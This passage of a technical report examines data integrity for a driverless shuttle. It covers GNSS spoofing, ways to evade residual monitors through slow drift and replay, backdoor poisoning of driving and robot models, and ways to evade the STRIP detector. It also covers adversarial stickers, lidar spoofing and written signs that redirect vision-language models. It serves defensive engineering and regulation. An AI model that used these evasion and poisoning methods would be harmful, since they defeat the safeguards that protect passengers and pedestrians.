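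Automatic counts are more complete for jamming than for spoofing. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) uses data recorded by aircraft and reports 57 losses of GPS signal per 1,000 flights in 2025, up from 28 in 2021. These figures would omit a successfully spoofed receiver that never lost its signal, as may happen. EASA (2026) looks for spoofing in pairs of reported positions that imply an impossible speed. Its list for the 30 days to 25 November 2026 contains 49 affected regions, ten of them marked for spoofing, including Bucharest's. An attacker who shifts the reported position slowly enough would escape this test.

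Over Romania, on the night of 1 December 2025, a Dan Air Airbus A319 on its way from London Luton to Bacău strayed far off course. Desteptarea's *Serious Incident Involving Dan Air Airbus A319 During Approach to Bacău* gives the timeline:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:32 | GPS performance begins to degrade in the cruise |
| 23:45 | Controllers tell the crew that the radar position and the cockpit position differ by about 3.5 nautical miles |
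| 23:55 | The terrain alarm sounds and the crew abandon the approach |
| 00:20 | The aircraft lands safely after a second approach under radar guidance |

BEA's *Serious incident to the Airbus A319 registered YR-URS operated by Dan Air*, a notice from the French accident investigator, records that the navigation system was indicating "HIGH ACCURACY" when the aircraft was about 4 nautical miles (7.4 kilometres) to the right of the approach path, 185 times the horizontal alert limit of an LPV-200 approach. The cockpit had also displayed several GPS fault messages. Dan Air's internal inquiry blamed spoofing and listed fatigue and the crew's trust in GPS among the contributing factors. Vulcan (2026), in *Atac de tip GPS spoofing asupra unui avion Dan Air*, an article on the official Romanian report, also describes a spoofing attack, on an aircraft with 96 passengers.

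The controllers noticed the error because their radar did not depend on the aircraft's satellite position. The shuttle has no controller watching it on radar, so its builders would have to install an independent source of position data and a program that compares it with the satellite position.

### Authentication and inertial checks

One defence is to authenticate the signal. Galileo, the European satellite system, has offered this to civil users since July 2025. Its satellites attach a cryptographic code to their messages and disclose the key only afterwards, so a forger cannot compute a valid code in time. The receiver must wait about half a minute for the key. At 25 km/h, the shuttle travels about 200 metres in that time. The delay is also five times the time to alert permitted for an LPV-200 approach.

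Authentication also does not stop an attacker who rebroadcasts genuine signals, because it verifies the contents of a message but not the route it took. If someone puts an antenna on a roof 60 metres from the shuttle and retransmits everything it receives at a higher power, every code is valid, but the shuttle's receiver calculates the position of the roof instead of its own.

An inertial unit, which measures acceleration and rotation, is immune to radio interference. It can easily catch crude attacks, such as the jumps of up to 6,300 kilometres that ships in the Red Sea area reported in early 2025, according to Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*. But its own errors accumulate. A constant acceleration error of 0.02 m/s², plausible for a cheap unit, grows within a minute to

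½ × 0.02 × 60² = 36 metres.

To limit this drift, many systems keep correcting the inertial position with the satellite position. A spoofer who shifts the satellite position slowly can therefore shift the inertial position too, leaving the check without an independent reference. This is why the GPS Spoofing Workgroup advised crews to deselect the hybrid inertial mode before entering an affected area. The group added that removing GPS from the flight management computer does not protect other equipment that uses GPS, such as the terrain alarm.

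Antennas that distinguish signals by direction could help, because a spoofer's signals usually all arrive from one direction, while real satellites are spread across the sky. According to EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026), a standards group has only just begun to evaluate such antennas for aircraft. The plan assumes that interference will persist, finds it impossible to fit technical solutions to all aircraft types in the short term, and relies on operational measures for the next three years. In *Safe Flight Operations in a more fragmented and conflicted world*, published in Careen, IATA's head of operations and safety asks governments to keep ground-based beacons until robust alternatives exist.

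### Recovering the truth from corrupted sensors

The shuttle can cross-check its sensors in more ways than an aircraft in cloud can, because it can match its lidar data with a map of the buildings along the route. But when two sources disagree, the system still has to determine which is correct. The theory of secure state estimation gives the conditions under which it can do so.

Suppose an attacker controls at most s of a shuttle's sensors and can make them report anything. The engineers don't know which sensors the attacker controls, but want to recover the shuttle's state, here its position and speed. A system is observable if its sensor readings over time, together with the equations of motion, fit only one state. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) gives the central result for sensors without noise: engineers can recover the exact state if,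 and only if, the system stays observable no matter which 2s sensors they remove.

The number is 2s rather than s because two states might each explain the readings, each on the assumption that some set of at most s sensors is corrupted. At least p − 2s sensors are uncorrupted under both explanations, so both states would produce the same readings on them. If those sensors are enough to determine the state, the two states must be identical. Conversely, suppose two different states produce the same readings on some group of p − 2s sensors. If half of the remaining sensors give readings that match one state and half give readings that match the other, it is impossible to determine which half is corrupted.

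With three sensors and one attacker, p is 3 and s is 1, so each sensor on its own has to be enough. Suppose the shuttle has a satellite receiver, a lidar that it matches to the map, and an odometer on the wheels:

| Sensor | Reading |
|---|---|
| Satellite receiver | 160 m along the route, moving at 5 m/s |
| Lidar and map | 100 m along the route, moving at 5 m/s |
| Odometer | 5 m/s |

Either the satellite receiver is corrupted and the shuttle is at 100 metres, or the lidar is corrupted and the shuttle is at 160. The odometer reading fits both positions, because speed alone does not determine position. Counting wheel turns from the depot would help at first, but a 1 per cent error adds 30 metres per lap. The condition therefore fails, even though only one of the three sensors is corrupted. If the builders replace the odometer with a receiver for roadside radio beacons, and this also gives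 100 metres, then the satellite position must be false, provided that only one sensor is corrupted.

*A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) extends the condition to a class of nonlinear systems. No algorithm can recover the state once an attacker controls at least half of the sensors, as *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) points out. Checking the condition takes many tests in a large system. With 20 sensors, 5 of which may be attacked, there are 184,756 ways to remove ten.

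Real sensors are noisy, so engineers must accept a bounded error. If all three of the shuttle's sources measure position and the uncorrupted ones are accurate to within 2 metres, the shuttle can use the middle reading. When at most one reading is corrupted, the middle one is either uncorrupted or between two uncorrupted ones, so its error is at most 2 metres.

The weak point is the assumption about s. One spoofer deceives three satellite receivers together, so for this attack they count as one sensor. Even independent sensors don't help if the system doesn't use them. gCaptain's *Near Grounding Incident in Great Barrier Reef Attributed to GPS Malfunction* describes a ship with three GPS units, one of which began giving wrong positions, probably because of a faulty antenna. All the navigation displays showed the wrong position, and the ship came within 200 metres of a reef that it would normally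 have passed at 1,500 metres. The pilot realised the danger from the colour of a navigation light.

### Residual tests and replayed data

Vehicles with too few sensors for full recovery can still use a residual test. At each step, a program predicts the next measurement from its latest estimate and the vehicle's motion. The residual is the actual measurement minus the prediction, and a residual above a threshold sets off an alarm.

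The threshold can't be too low. Suppose the shuttle checks its position ten times a second and its residuals normally have a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. A threshold of 1.5 metres would cause a false alarm every 37 seconds on average. A threshold of 2.5 metres would cause about one every two days, which is tolerable, but it would also let an attacker introduce larger errors without triggering the alarm.

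Suppose the program corrects its estimate by a fifth of the residual in each cycle, and a spoofer moves the false position 10 centimetres further from the truth every cycle. The estimate follows, and the average residual settles at 0.5 metres, where the correction equals 10 centimetres. This is far below the threshold, yet after one minute the error is 60 metres. A test that averages the residuals over ten seconds would catch this, because ordinary noise largely cancels out and a steady push does not. The spoofer can respond by slowing to 5 centimetres a second, which takes 20 minutes to reach 60 metres. At full speed, a worn tyre that makes the odometer wrong by 1 per cent causes a discrepancy of more than 5 centimetres a second.

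Replayed data can pass even a well-tuned residual test. For example, an attacker with access to all the sensor messages could record a minute of them while the shuttle waits at a stop, then play them back later at the same stop as the shuttle rolls slowly down a slope. The replayed messages show a constant position and zero speed, with real sensor noise. The test uses a model of the vehicle to predict each reading from earlier ones, which are also replayed, so the residuals are as small as they were during the recording. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, replayed normal readings to hide its sabotage of Iranian centrifuges.

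Time stamps protected by cryptographic codes expose a replay on the internal network, but they don't help if the attacker feeds old signals to the sensor itself. To detect this, engineers can add a watermark, a small random variation in the commands. If a shuttle varies its speed in this way, genuine sensor data will show the same variations and a recording will not. Watermarking makes the ride somewhat less comfortable and uses extra energy, and it fails against an attacker who can read the commands and simulate the response.

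### The Boeing 737 MAX

Measurements can lose their integrity even without an attack, and the results can be disastrous. The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too large. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the sensor in use read about 21 degrees higher than the other. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft hit the sea, killing 189 people. In March 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died.

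Signal integrity failed because a grossly wrong angle of attack reached MCAS without effective warning. Nobody had tampered with the readings, so data integrity was not the problem. The design included an alert for disagreement between the two sensors, but because of a software error, it worked only on aircraft whose airlines had bought an optional display.

Safety integrity had failed earlier, in the hazard assessment, when Boeing classed an unintended activation in normal flight as "major" on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise and counter it. If Boeing had classed it as catastrophic, the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe would have prohibited reliance on one sensor.

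The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and switches off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. Comparing two sensors can show that one is wrong, but not which one. Switching off is acceptable for MCAS because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. The shuttle cannot drive without a position estimate, so if it has only two position sources and they disagree, it has to stop. An attacker who only wants to stop the shuttle therefore needs to corrupt just one source.

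## Integrity of training data, models and software updates

Even when its sensors measure correctly, the shuttle will misread a street if its pedestrian detector was trained on bad images or if someone has replaced the detector's weights. Checking the sensors cannot reveal either problem, because both arise before the journey starts. A learned component goes through eight steps from raw data to installation in the vehicle, and mistakes and tampering can occur at each one.

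| Step | Possible mistake | Possible tampering | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | The pictures include no wheelchair users | A contributor supplies doctored video | Comparison with the operating conditions, record of sources |
| Labelling | An annotator marks a woman with a pushchair as a vehicle | An annotator mislabels on purpose | Second opinion on a random sample |
| Storage | Copying corrupts some files | An intruder swaps files | Digital fingerprints of the files |
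| Pre-trained parts | The supplier trained the network for a different camera | The supplier's network hides a harmful behaviour | Supplier's documents, the buyer's own tests |
| Training | An engineer uses an outdated data set | Someone edits the training program | Repeatable training runs |
| Compression | Rounding reverses close decisions | The network misbehaves only once compressed | Comparison with the original, picture by picture |
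| Installation | A technician loads last month's weights | Someone replaces the weights | Signature check at start-up |
| Update | The download breaks off | Someone sends a forged or outdated update | Signature, version counter, return to the old version |

### Data quality objectives

In its concept paper on machine learning, EASA expects developers to write down data quality requirements (objective DA-04), verify the data against them throughout the work (DM-07), and confirm at the end that the test data cover the whole operational design domain (DM-08). The requirements include completeness, representativeness, accurate labels and a known origin.

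Completeness means that the data include every kind of situation in the domain. One suggested check is to divide the domain into boxes, one for each combination of conditions, and count the examples in each. If the shuttle's engineers describe a street by four parameters, such as rain, height of the sun, crowding and distance to the nearest pedestrian, and split each into five ranges, they get 5⁴ = 625 boxes, which a million pictures could plausibly fill. Ten parameters give 5¹⁰ boxes, nearly ten million, so a million pictures would leave most of them empty. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) calls this growth a significant engineering hurdle.

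EASA asks developers to cover all pairs of parameters when they evaluate the trained model. Ten parameters form 45 pairs with 25 combinations of values each, or 1,125 combinations in total. Covering these is feasible, but it could miss a failure that requires three conditions at once, such as a wheelchair user, a low sun and a wet road.

Representativeness means that situations occur in the data as often as they do in reality. Suppose it rains during 20 per cent of the shuttle's service, but only 1,500 of its 10,000 test pictures show rain. The engineers expected 2,000 with rain and 8,000 without. A chi-squared test squares each difference, divides it by the expected number and adds up the results:

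500² / 2,000 + 500² / 8,000 ≈ 156.

If the pictures are independent, chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only one time in twenty, so this data set fails. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) compares the data with the required distribution in this way, one parameter at a time. But a data set can have the right shares of rain and school-run traffic and still contain no pictures of a school run in the rain. EASA also warns that such parameters may not describe images in enough detail, because nobody can list every possible background.

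Completeness and representativeness can conflict. If a pedestrian steps out dangerously late in one of every 10,000 encounters, a representative set of 10,000 encounters contains about one such case, which is far too few for training or testing. Engineers can collect extra rare cases and give them less weight when estimating the error rate, as in importance sampling.

A second annotator can check the labels by relabelling a random sample. If a sample of 3,000 labels contains no mistakes, the engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 0.1 per cent. A set of a million labels could still contain up to 1,000 wrong ones.

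To establish provenance, developers need a record that traces each data set back to its sources, with every processing step repeatable. They can protect the record with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one bit of a file. A matching hash shows that the file has not changed since the hash was computed, but it does not show whether a contributor doctored a video before then.

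### Authentic but unfit, fit but tampered with

Authentic data can still be unsuitable for training. Suppose the shuttle's builders buy a million street pictures, all taken in July from the roof of a van. Every hash matches, and the seller has documented every source. But the pictures show hardly any umbrellas or winter coats, and the van's camera sat a metre higher than the shuttle's, so a detector trained on them may do badly on the shuttle in November.

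A data set can also pass the statistical tests after someone has tampered with it. Suppose an intruder edits a small sticker onto the bags of 1 per cent of the pedestrians and relabels those people as background. The shares of rain, crowds and low sun stay the same, so the data set still passes. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) acknowledges that its method's coverage figures do not establish every aspect of data quality, and leaves the tracing of sources to the developer's wider data management.

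### Poisoning and backdoors

The sticker is an example of poisoning, the deliberate alteration of training data to change what a model learns. It creates a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. The network learns to recognise people from most of the pictures, but the altered ones train it to ignore anyone with the sticker. Its ordinary performance barely changes because the sticker is absent from ordinary pictures.

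A test set of any size will miss the backdoor if none of its pictures contain the sticker. A test set drawn from the same altered collection is even more misleading, because the network's wrong answers match the altered labels and count as correct. This can happen even when the training and test sets have no pictures in common, so the engineers would need test pictures from a separate source, labeled by different people.

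In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) planted a backdoor in a driving model that predicts the next four frames of a camera video from the previous four. A separate module uses the model's internal forecast to plan the vehicle's path. In about 1,400 of the 28,130 training sequences (5 per cent), they inserted an oncoming delivery rider in yellow into the first four frames. They did not add the rider to the next four, so the model learned to predict that such riders would vanish.

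When the rider was visible in all four input frames, the attack succeeded in 86.2 per cent of cases. The rider disappeared from the predicted video, and the planning module produced a path that continued forward when the vehicle should have slowed or stopped. Scores on the usual measures of video quality and path accuracy were comparable with those of a clean model. The planning module's own training data were clean, so an audit of those data would not have revealed the attack. The experiment used recorded driving data, not a moving vehicle.

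In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested four models that control robot arms. They tried to make the robot carry out a complete task of the attacker's choice, rather than just fail, when a certain object was in view. For example, the robot would pick up a cup instead of the bowl it had been told to fetch.

| Attack | Share of training data altered | Training process | Success with the trigger | Ordinary performance |
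|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuai and colleagues, driving | 5% | Ordinary | 86.2% | Comparable |
| Huang and colleagues, robot arms | 1% | Controlled by the attacker | 78.2% | About 4 points lower |
| Best earlier method in the same robot tests | 1% | Ordinary | 15.5% | About 10 points lower |

The two robot results suggest that when only a small share of the data is altered, control over the training process matters more than the data themselves. An outsider who adds a few bad demonstrations to a dataset achieves much less than a supplier who trains the model and sells it. The customer would also have trouble noticing a 4-point loss without a clean copy of the same model for comparison. Even Huang and colleagues took their clean figures from published evaluations, whose test conditions may differ from theirs.

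Backdoors are less reliable outside simulation. *AttackVLA* (2025) reports that in 200 trials on a real robot arm, a backdoor made the robot carry out the attacker's task 50 per cent of the time. The same models scored only 60 per cent on ordinary tasks, which no vehicle maker would accept. These results predate the two attacks in the table by a year, so they are weak evidence of what an attacker could do now.

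### Finding a backdoor

At the published poisoning rates, a small random audit would probably include some altered data. An auditor who wants a 95 per cent chance of including at least one altered sequence needs about 60 random sequences when 5 per cent are altered, and about 300 when 1 per cent are, by the same calculation as for miles without a death. Recognising the altered sequence is harder. In the driving attack, each frame looks plausible by itself and the rider vanishes between the fourth and fifth frames, so an auditor would have to watch whole sequences. Other alterations leave no visible mark in the pictures. *State Backdoor* (2026) uses the robot's own state as the trigger, and *SilentDrift* (2026) alters only one demonstration per task.

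An audit also requires access to the data, which sellers of ready-made networks may not provide. For these networks, EASA lets developers rely on the seller's documentation for much of the training process, but requires them to test the network on their own data. Developers must also identify and deactivate functions they do not use. This step would miss a backdoor, because a backdoor is an unused function that appears in no documentation.

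STRIP, a detection method from 2019, looks for inputs that contain a trigger. It blends the suspect picture with many clean ones and runs the network on each blend. With an ordinary picture of a pedestrian, the blends confuse the network. It might give "pedestrian" 40 per cent, "vehicle" 35 per cent and "background" 25 per cent. The entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is then

−(0.40 log₂ 0.40 + 0.35 log₂ 0.35 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25) ≈ 1.56 bits.

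A strong trigger overrides whatever is behind it, so the network might give "background" 98 per cent and "pedestrian" 2 per cent on nearly every blend. The entropy is then only about 0.14 bits, so STRIP raises an alarm.

EASA mentions STRIP as a possible way to verify a model's robustness against poisoning before it enters service. This is a weak safeguard because engineers at that stage do not know the trigger and probably have no picture containing it. They could run STRIP in the vehicle instead, but with 100 blends per picture and ten pictures a second, the on-board computer would have to run the network an extra 1,000 times a second.

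The method also assumes that the trigger survives blending and works against any background. An attacker can avoid detection by training the network to respond only in certain scenes, or to give suitably uncertain answers to blended pictures. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) describes a trigger made up of nearby vehicles driving in a particular pattern, which blending single pictures would not test properly. Another limitation is that STRIP measures uncertainty about labels, while a planning network outputs a path. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) therefore tests robot backdoors with additional checks, including one for shifts in the distribution of the robot's actions.

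An independent safeguard may be more useful than a better detector. A yellow rider whom the driving model fails to detect still appears as a solid object in the lidar data, so a monitor with its own obstacle check would brake for him whatever the trigger was. EASA accepts that no protective measure has proved effective in all cases, and wants systems to fail safely under unforeseen attacks. But under its guidance, such a safeguard can compensate only for gaps in learning assurance and explainability, so a developer could not use it to justify skipping the work on poisoning.

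### From the tested model to the installed one

Even after the detector has passed all its tests and the engineers are satisfied with the data, they still have to show that the network in the shuttle is the one they tested. The first requirement is configuration control, which means that every version has an identity and nobody changes it without a record. EASA applies this to the collected data, the training, validation and test sets, and all the tools that transformed the data, as well as the program. It does not accept models that continue to learn in service, so the weights may change only through an update.

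Engineers often deliberately install a different network from the one they tested, because the original is too large or too slow for the on-board computer. They commonly compress it by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits. With 8 bits for each weight and a range of −1 to 1, the permitted values are 2/255, or about 0.008, apart, so rounding moves each weight by up to 0.004. In a neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs of size 1, these changes mostly cancel out, but the sum still typically moves by about 0.07. That can be enough to reverse the decision if the network scored "pedestrian" at 2.05 and "shadow" at 2.00.

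A compressed network can match the original's overall accuracy without being equivalent to it. If each network gets 200 of 10,000 pictures wrong, they could disagree on as many as 400, because they may fail on different pictures. Engineers should compare the outputs picture by picture, with a tolerance they set in advance.

EASA requires developers to treat any compression that affects behaviour as part of training, so they must verify the compressed network again. It also expects them to examine the differences between the training computer and the on-board one, and to repeat the performance test with the final version. Szász et al. built a network with a hidden switch that flips only on certain hardware, which is a good reason to run these tests on the actual chip. Existing hardware guidance is incomplete for graphics processors, partly because their internal timing can vary from run to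 run.

### Signed software and secure start-up

Once the final version has passed, the manufacturer computes its hash and signs the hash with a secret key. The shuttle holds the matching public key, which can check the signature but cannot create a new one. In secure start-up, a small program in permanent memory checks the next program's signature before starting it. That program then checks the operating system, which checks the driving software. The signature must also cover the file of weights, or an intruder could replace the detector without changing any code.

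A valid signature shows that the holder of the key signed the files and that nobody has changed them since. The signature check does not test quality, so a poisoned network with a valid signature starts up normally. An old version with a known fault also has a valid signature, so the shuttle needs a counter that makes it refuse anything older than the current version. The check at start-up also does not protect against changes to the memory while the shuttle is driving.

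A shuttle bus may stay in service for twenty years, and nobody can guarantee that a signature algorithm will remain secure for that long. A large quantum computer could break the RSA and elliptic-curve signatures in common use, and a mathematical advance could weaken them sooner. If the shuttle's permanent memory supports only one algorithm and someone breaks that algorithm, attackers can sign their own updates, and the manufacturer must replace hardware to fix the problem.

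Builders can prepare for this by including a second algorithm of a different type from the start, or by making the first one replaceable. The replacement has to arrive before the old algorithm fails, because the shuttle will use the old algorithm to check that the replacement is genuine. The shuttle must also have room for larger signatures. A common elliptic-curve signature takes 64 bytes, while one made with ML-DSA, a standard designed to resist quantum computers, takes at least 2,420.

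### Rules for updates and information security

UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, covers software updates for road vehicles. Its companion, Regulation 155, covers cybersecurity more generally. Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to run an audited software update management system, whose certificate lasts at most three years. For each update, they must record the software versions before and after, identify which vehicles can take it, and assess whether it affects safety or any approved function. The vehicle must accept only authentic, unaltered updates. If an update fails partway through, the vehicle must return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

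The software relevant to a vehicle's approval has an identification number that inspectors can read from the vehicle. The manufacturer has to change this number only when an update requires a new or extended approval, so two shuttles with the same number may run different weights. To find out which weights a shuttle has, an investigator would need the manufacturer's records of versions and hashes. The regulation covers only the delivery and documentation of updates, not training data, so a manufacturer could comply fully and still deliver a detector trained on poisoned data.

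Aviation's Part-IS rules apply to organisations rather than individual products. According to Jones Day's *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), they have applied to design and production organisations since 16 October 2025, and to airlines, maintenance firms and others since 22 February 2026. These organisations must manage information security risks that could affect safety, including risks from suppliers, and report certain incidents and vulnerabilities. They have 18 months from the February date to comply fully, and fines can reach 4 per cent of annual turnover. Part-IS is general, but EASA expects organisations that develop learned components to assess the threat of poisoned training, validation and test data.

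These aviation objectives cover systems that assist people or work alongside them. In a paper for regulators in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) reports it published a draft of the next issue of its concept paper on 3 June 2026. Its classification of AI includes systems that operate with little or no human intervention in real time, the category closest to the driverless shuttle. The paper suggests that authorities ask applicants how they selected, labelled and protected their data.

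The most specific rules on poisoning are in prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* draft on cybersecurity, released for comment in May 2026. It supports the EU AI Act's cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems. It covers data poisoning and the poisoning of pre-trained components separately, with measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each type of attack. The AI Act applies to road vehicles and aircraft mainly through sector-specific rules, so the standard would not automatically bind the shuttle's builders, but they could adopt it voluntarily.

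CEN-CENELEC states that the draft's measures do not guarantee protection against all attacks, and lets developers use other techniques if they justify the choice in their documentation. The draft also has a clause on testing resistance to poisoning. Any such test has the same limitation as STRIP, because testers have to look for a trigger that only the attacker knows.

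## Adversarial resilience: withstanding inputs chosen to cause failure

An attacker can mislead the shuttle without tampering with its training data, software or sensors. A few printed stickers on a stop sign may be enough to keep the network from recognising it. The altered sign is an adversarial input, meaning an input chosen to make the system fail. A laser aimed at the lidar can also be one, as can a sentence painted on a wall if the vehicle's software can read text.

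### Noise, worst-case inputs and resilience

Rain, dust and a scratched lens disturb the shuttle's pictures at random. A network is robust to noise if it usually gives the right answer despite such disturbances. It is robust to worst-case inputs if it gives the right answer under every disturbance up to a stated size.

A network can be very good at the first and hopeless at the second. Suppose a simple detector multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and reports a pedestrian if the total is above zero. One pedestrian scores 1. Random noise then moves every pixel up or down by 0.02, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by

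0.01 × 0.02 × √10,000 = 0.02.

An attacker who knows the weights moves every pixel by the same 0.02, but always in the direction that lowers the score:

0.01 × 0.02 × 10,000 = 2.

The score falls to −1 and the detector misses the pedestrian, although a person would hardly notice any change in the picture. Real networks are more complicated, but they often respond similarly to small changes in their input. The shuttle's builders could therefore run thousands of tests with noisy pictures and learn almost nothing about how the system would withstand an attacker.

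Resilience is a property of the whole vehicle and the people who run it. *Digital Guardians* (Bagchi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to maintain safety and critical functions despite attacks, faults and other disruptions. The paper argues that a system can rarely return to full function after a disruption nobody planned for, so engineers should design for recovery that is "just good enough". If stickers hide a stop sign from the shuttle's network, the shuttle could still slow down because its map shows a junction there. It could then drive slowly to the next stop and let its passengers off safely while someone removes the stickers.

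### Threat models

A claim that the shuttle resists attack means little unless its builders specify which attacks, using a threat model that describes the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and physical limits.

An attacker might want to hide a real object, make a false one appear, or just stop the shuttle. An attacker with white-box knowledge has the network's design and weights and can calculate the most harmful change, as in the example above. An attacker with black-box knowledge has neither, but can build the attack against a similar network they have access to, called a surrogate, and hope it also works on the shuttle. Researchers call this a transfer attack.

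An attacker can gain access by standing at the roadside, connecting to the shuttle's internal network or working for one of its suppliers. An attacker at the roadside faces physical limits. A sticker has to work from many distances and angles, in changing light, and use only colours a printer can produce. A laser has to stay pointed at a small moving sensor.

A fixed route makes the attacker's task easier. If the shuttle completes a lap every ten minutes for ten hours a day, it passes the same sign 60 times, so someone could try 60 variations of a sticker in a day and watch whether it brakes. EASA uses the term "oracle" for attacks that explore a model by feeding it carefully chosen inputs and observing the outputs, and warns that they can enable more harmful attacks. The shuttle's builders should allow for the possibility that an attacker who starts with no knowledge of the network may gain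 some.

### Signs, laser pulses and written instructions

Researchers have altered road signs mainly by putting stickers on a real sign or covering it with a printed poster. A hiding attack keeps a detection network from detecting a sign, while an appearing attack makes it detect one that isn't there. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) presented the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. Its altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled the system in real driving, and making them did not require knowledge of the system's internal workings.

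An attacker who fires laser pulses at a lidar can create points where there is no object or overwrite the points from a real one. Early demonstrations took place in controlled surroundings, so it was unclear whether the attacks would work in moving traffic. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle at High Speed and Long Distance* (Sato et al., 2025) describes a system that tracks the target vehicle automatically. The system worked from as far as 110 metres away, and it removed objects from the lidar data of a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h with a success rate of at least 96 per cent, down to a braking distance of 20 metres. The researchers also attacked a vehicle running a widely used self-driving program. A runtime assurance monitor that relies on a simple lidar check for solid obstacles would miss the same objects.

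Vision-language-action models can follow written instructions, so text that the camera picks up on signs, walls or lorries may influence them as well as the operator's typed commands. Older networks lack this weakness. In *CHAI*, Burbano and colleagues (2025) placed misleading written signs in view of related vision-language models, which interpret images and choose what a vehicle should do. The attack succeeded in up to 95.5 per cent of cases when a drone was tracking an object, 81.8 per cent in driving tasks and 68.1 per cent when a drone was choosing an emergency landing site. It also worked on a small robotic vehicle.

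Such a sign is easier to make than a pattern of pixels, and a passer-by may see nothing wrong with it. Training a model to ignore all text would not solve the problem, because a shuttle has to obey a "ROAD CLOSED" sign. This is another reason to keep a large model away from direct control, as Zheng and colleagues recommend. If the model can only add objects to a list, and a separate planner decides how to respond, text on a wall cannot directly make the shuttle accelerate, though it could still influence what the model puts on the list.

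### Stickers on four commercial cars

Most attacks on traffic sign recognition have targeted networks that researchers trained themselves. Manufacturers keep their networks secret, so it was unclear how much of this research applied to cars on sale. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie et al., 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, reports the first large-scale test on such cars.

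The team borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024. One recognised stop signs, two recognised speed-limit signs and one recognised both. The team chose three sticker designs, RP₂, SIB and FTE, which had already transferred from one network to another in physical tests. None of the original researchers had published their code, so the team rebuilt the attacks. On laboratory networks, the rebuilt versions of RP₂ and FTE came within 3 percentage points of the success rates first reported, and SIB did considerably better.

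The team made each design with two different surrogate networks and tried it on every combination of car and sign, which gave 3 × 2 × 5 = 30 set-ups. They drove each car towards the sign three times at 5 mph, on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed to react. The cars displayed the unaltered signs every time.

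Two of the 30 set-ups fooled a car in all three runs, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent for transfer attacks in the original papers.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Set-ups that fooled a commercial car |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

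The laboratory results were a poor predictor of which attacks would work on the cars. FTE, by far the most effective attack in the laboratory, never worked, while RP₂, the least effective, made one car miss a stop sign every time. Both successful attacks hid a stop sign from the same car, the only one that could recognise both stop and speed-limit signs. Neither kind of sticker hid a speed-limit sign from it. Wang and colleagues reported the weakness to the manufacturer and did not disclose which car it was.

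The sample is small for drawing conclusions about any one set-up, because an attack that works 63 per cent of the time would fail three times in a row in one case out of twenty. The team estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but this counts every car from five brands. They tested one model from each of four of those brands and included the fifth to protect the companies' anonymity. Without the fifth brand, the share would be roughly 19 to 30 per cent, depending on which brand it was, and even that assumes all of a brand's cars use the same system.

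### Why most of the stickers failed

Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory is a major reason. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four cars kept the detection until they had passed the spot, whereas ordinary tracking software keeps one for about three seconds at most.

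For a car with such a memory, a hiding attack has to work all the way to the sign, because one clear glimpse is enough to defeat it. An appearing attack has to work only once. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability f in each of m stretches of road, and each stretch is long enough for the car to memorise a sign. The chances of success over the whole approach are then

hiding: fᵐ

appearing: 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ.

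When f is 50 per cent and there are five stretches, the hiding attack succeeds about 3 per cent of the time and the appearing attack about 97 per cent. Earlier studies averaged the success rate over all camera frames, which would have given both attacks a rate of 50 per cent.

The team used this idea to recalculate the success of the three hiding attacks on laboratory networks, for normal speeds of 25 to 35 mph and several possible memorising times.

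| Attack | White-box: average over frames | White-box: whole approach | Transfer: average over frames | Transfer: whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Even attackers with full knowledge of the network mostly fail under this measure. But the multiplication treats each stretch as independent. A sticker that works in one second will probably work in the next, because the light and angle have barely changed, so the true success rates may be higher.

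Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the car that the stickers fooled had this kind of memory and the one car without it resisted all six attacks. The commercial networks probably also differ too much from the surrogates, and some manufacturers have probably tuned theirs more carefully for certain signs.

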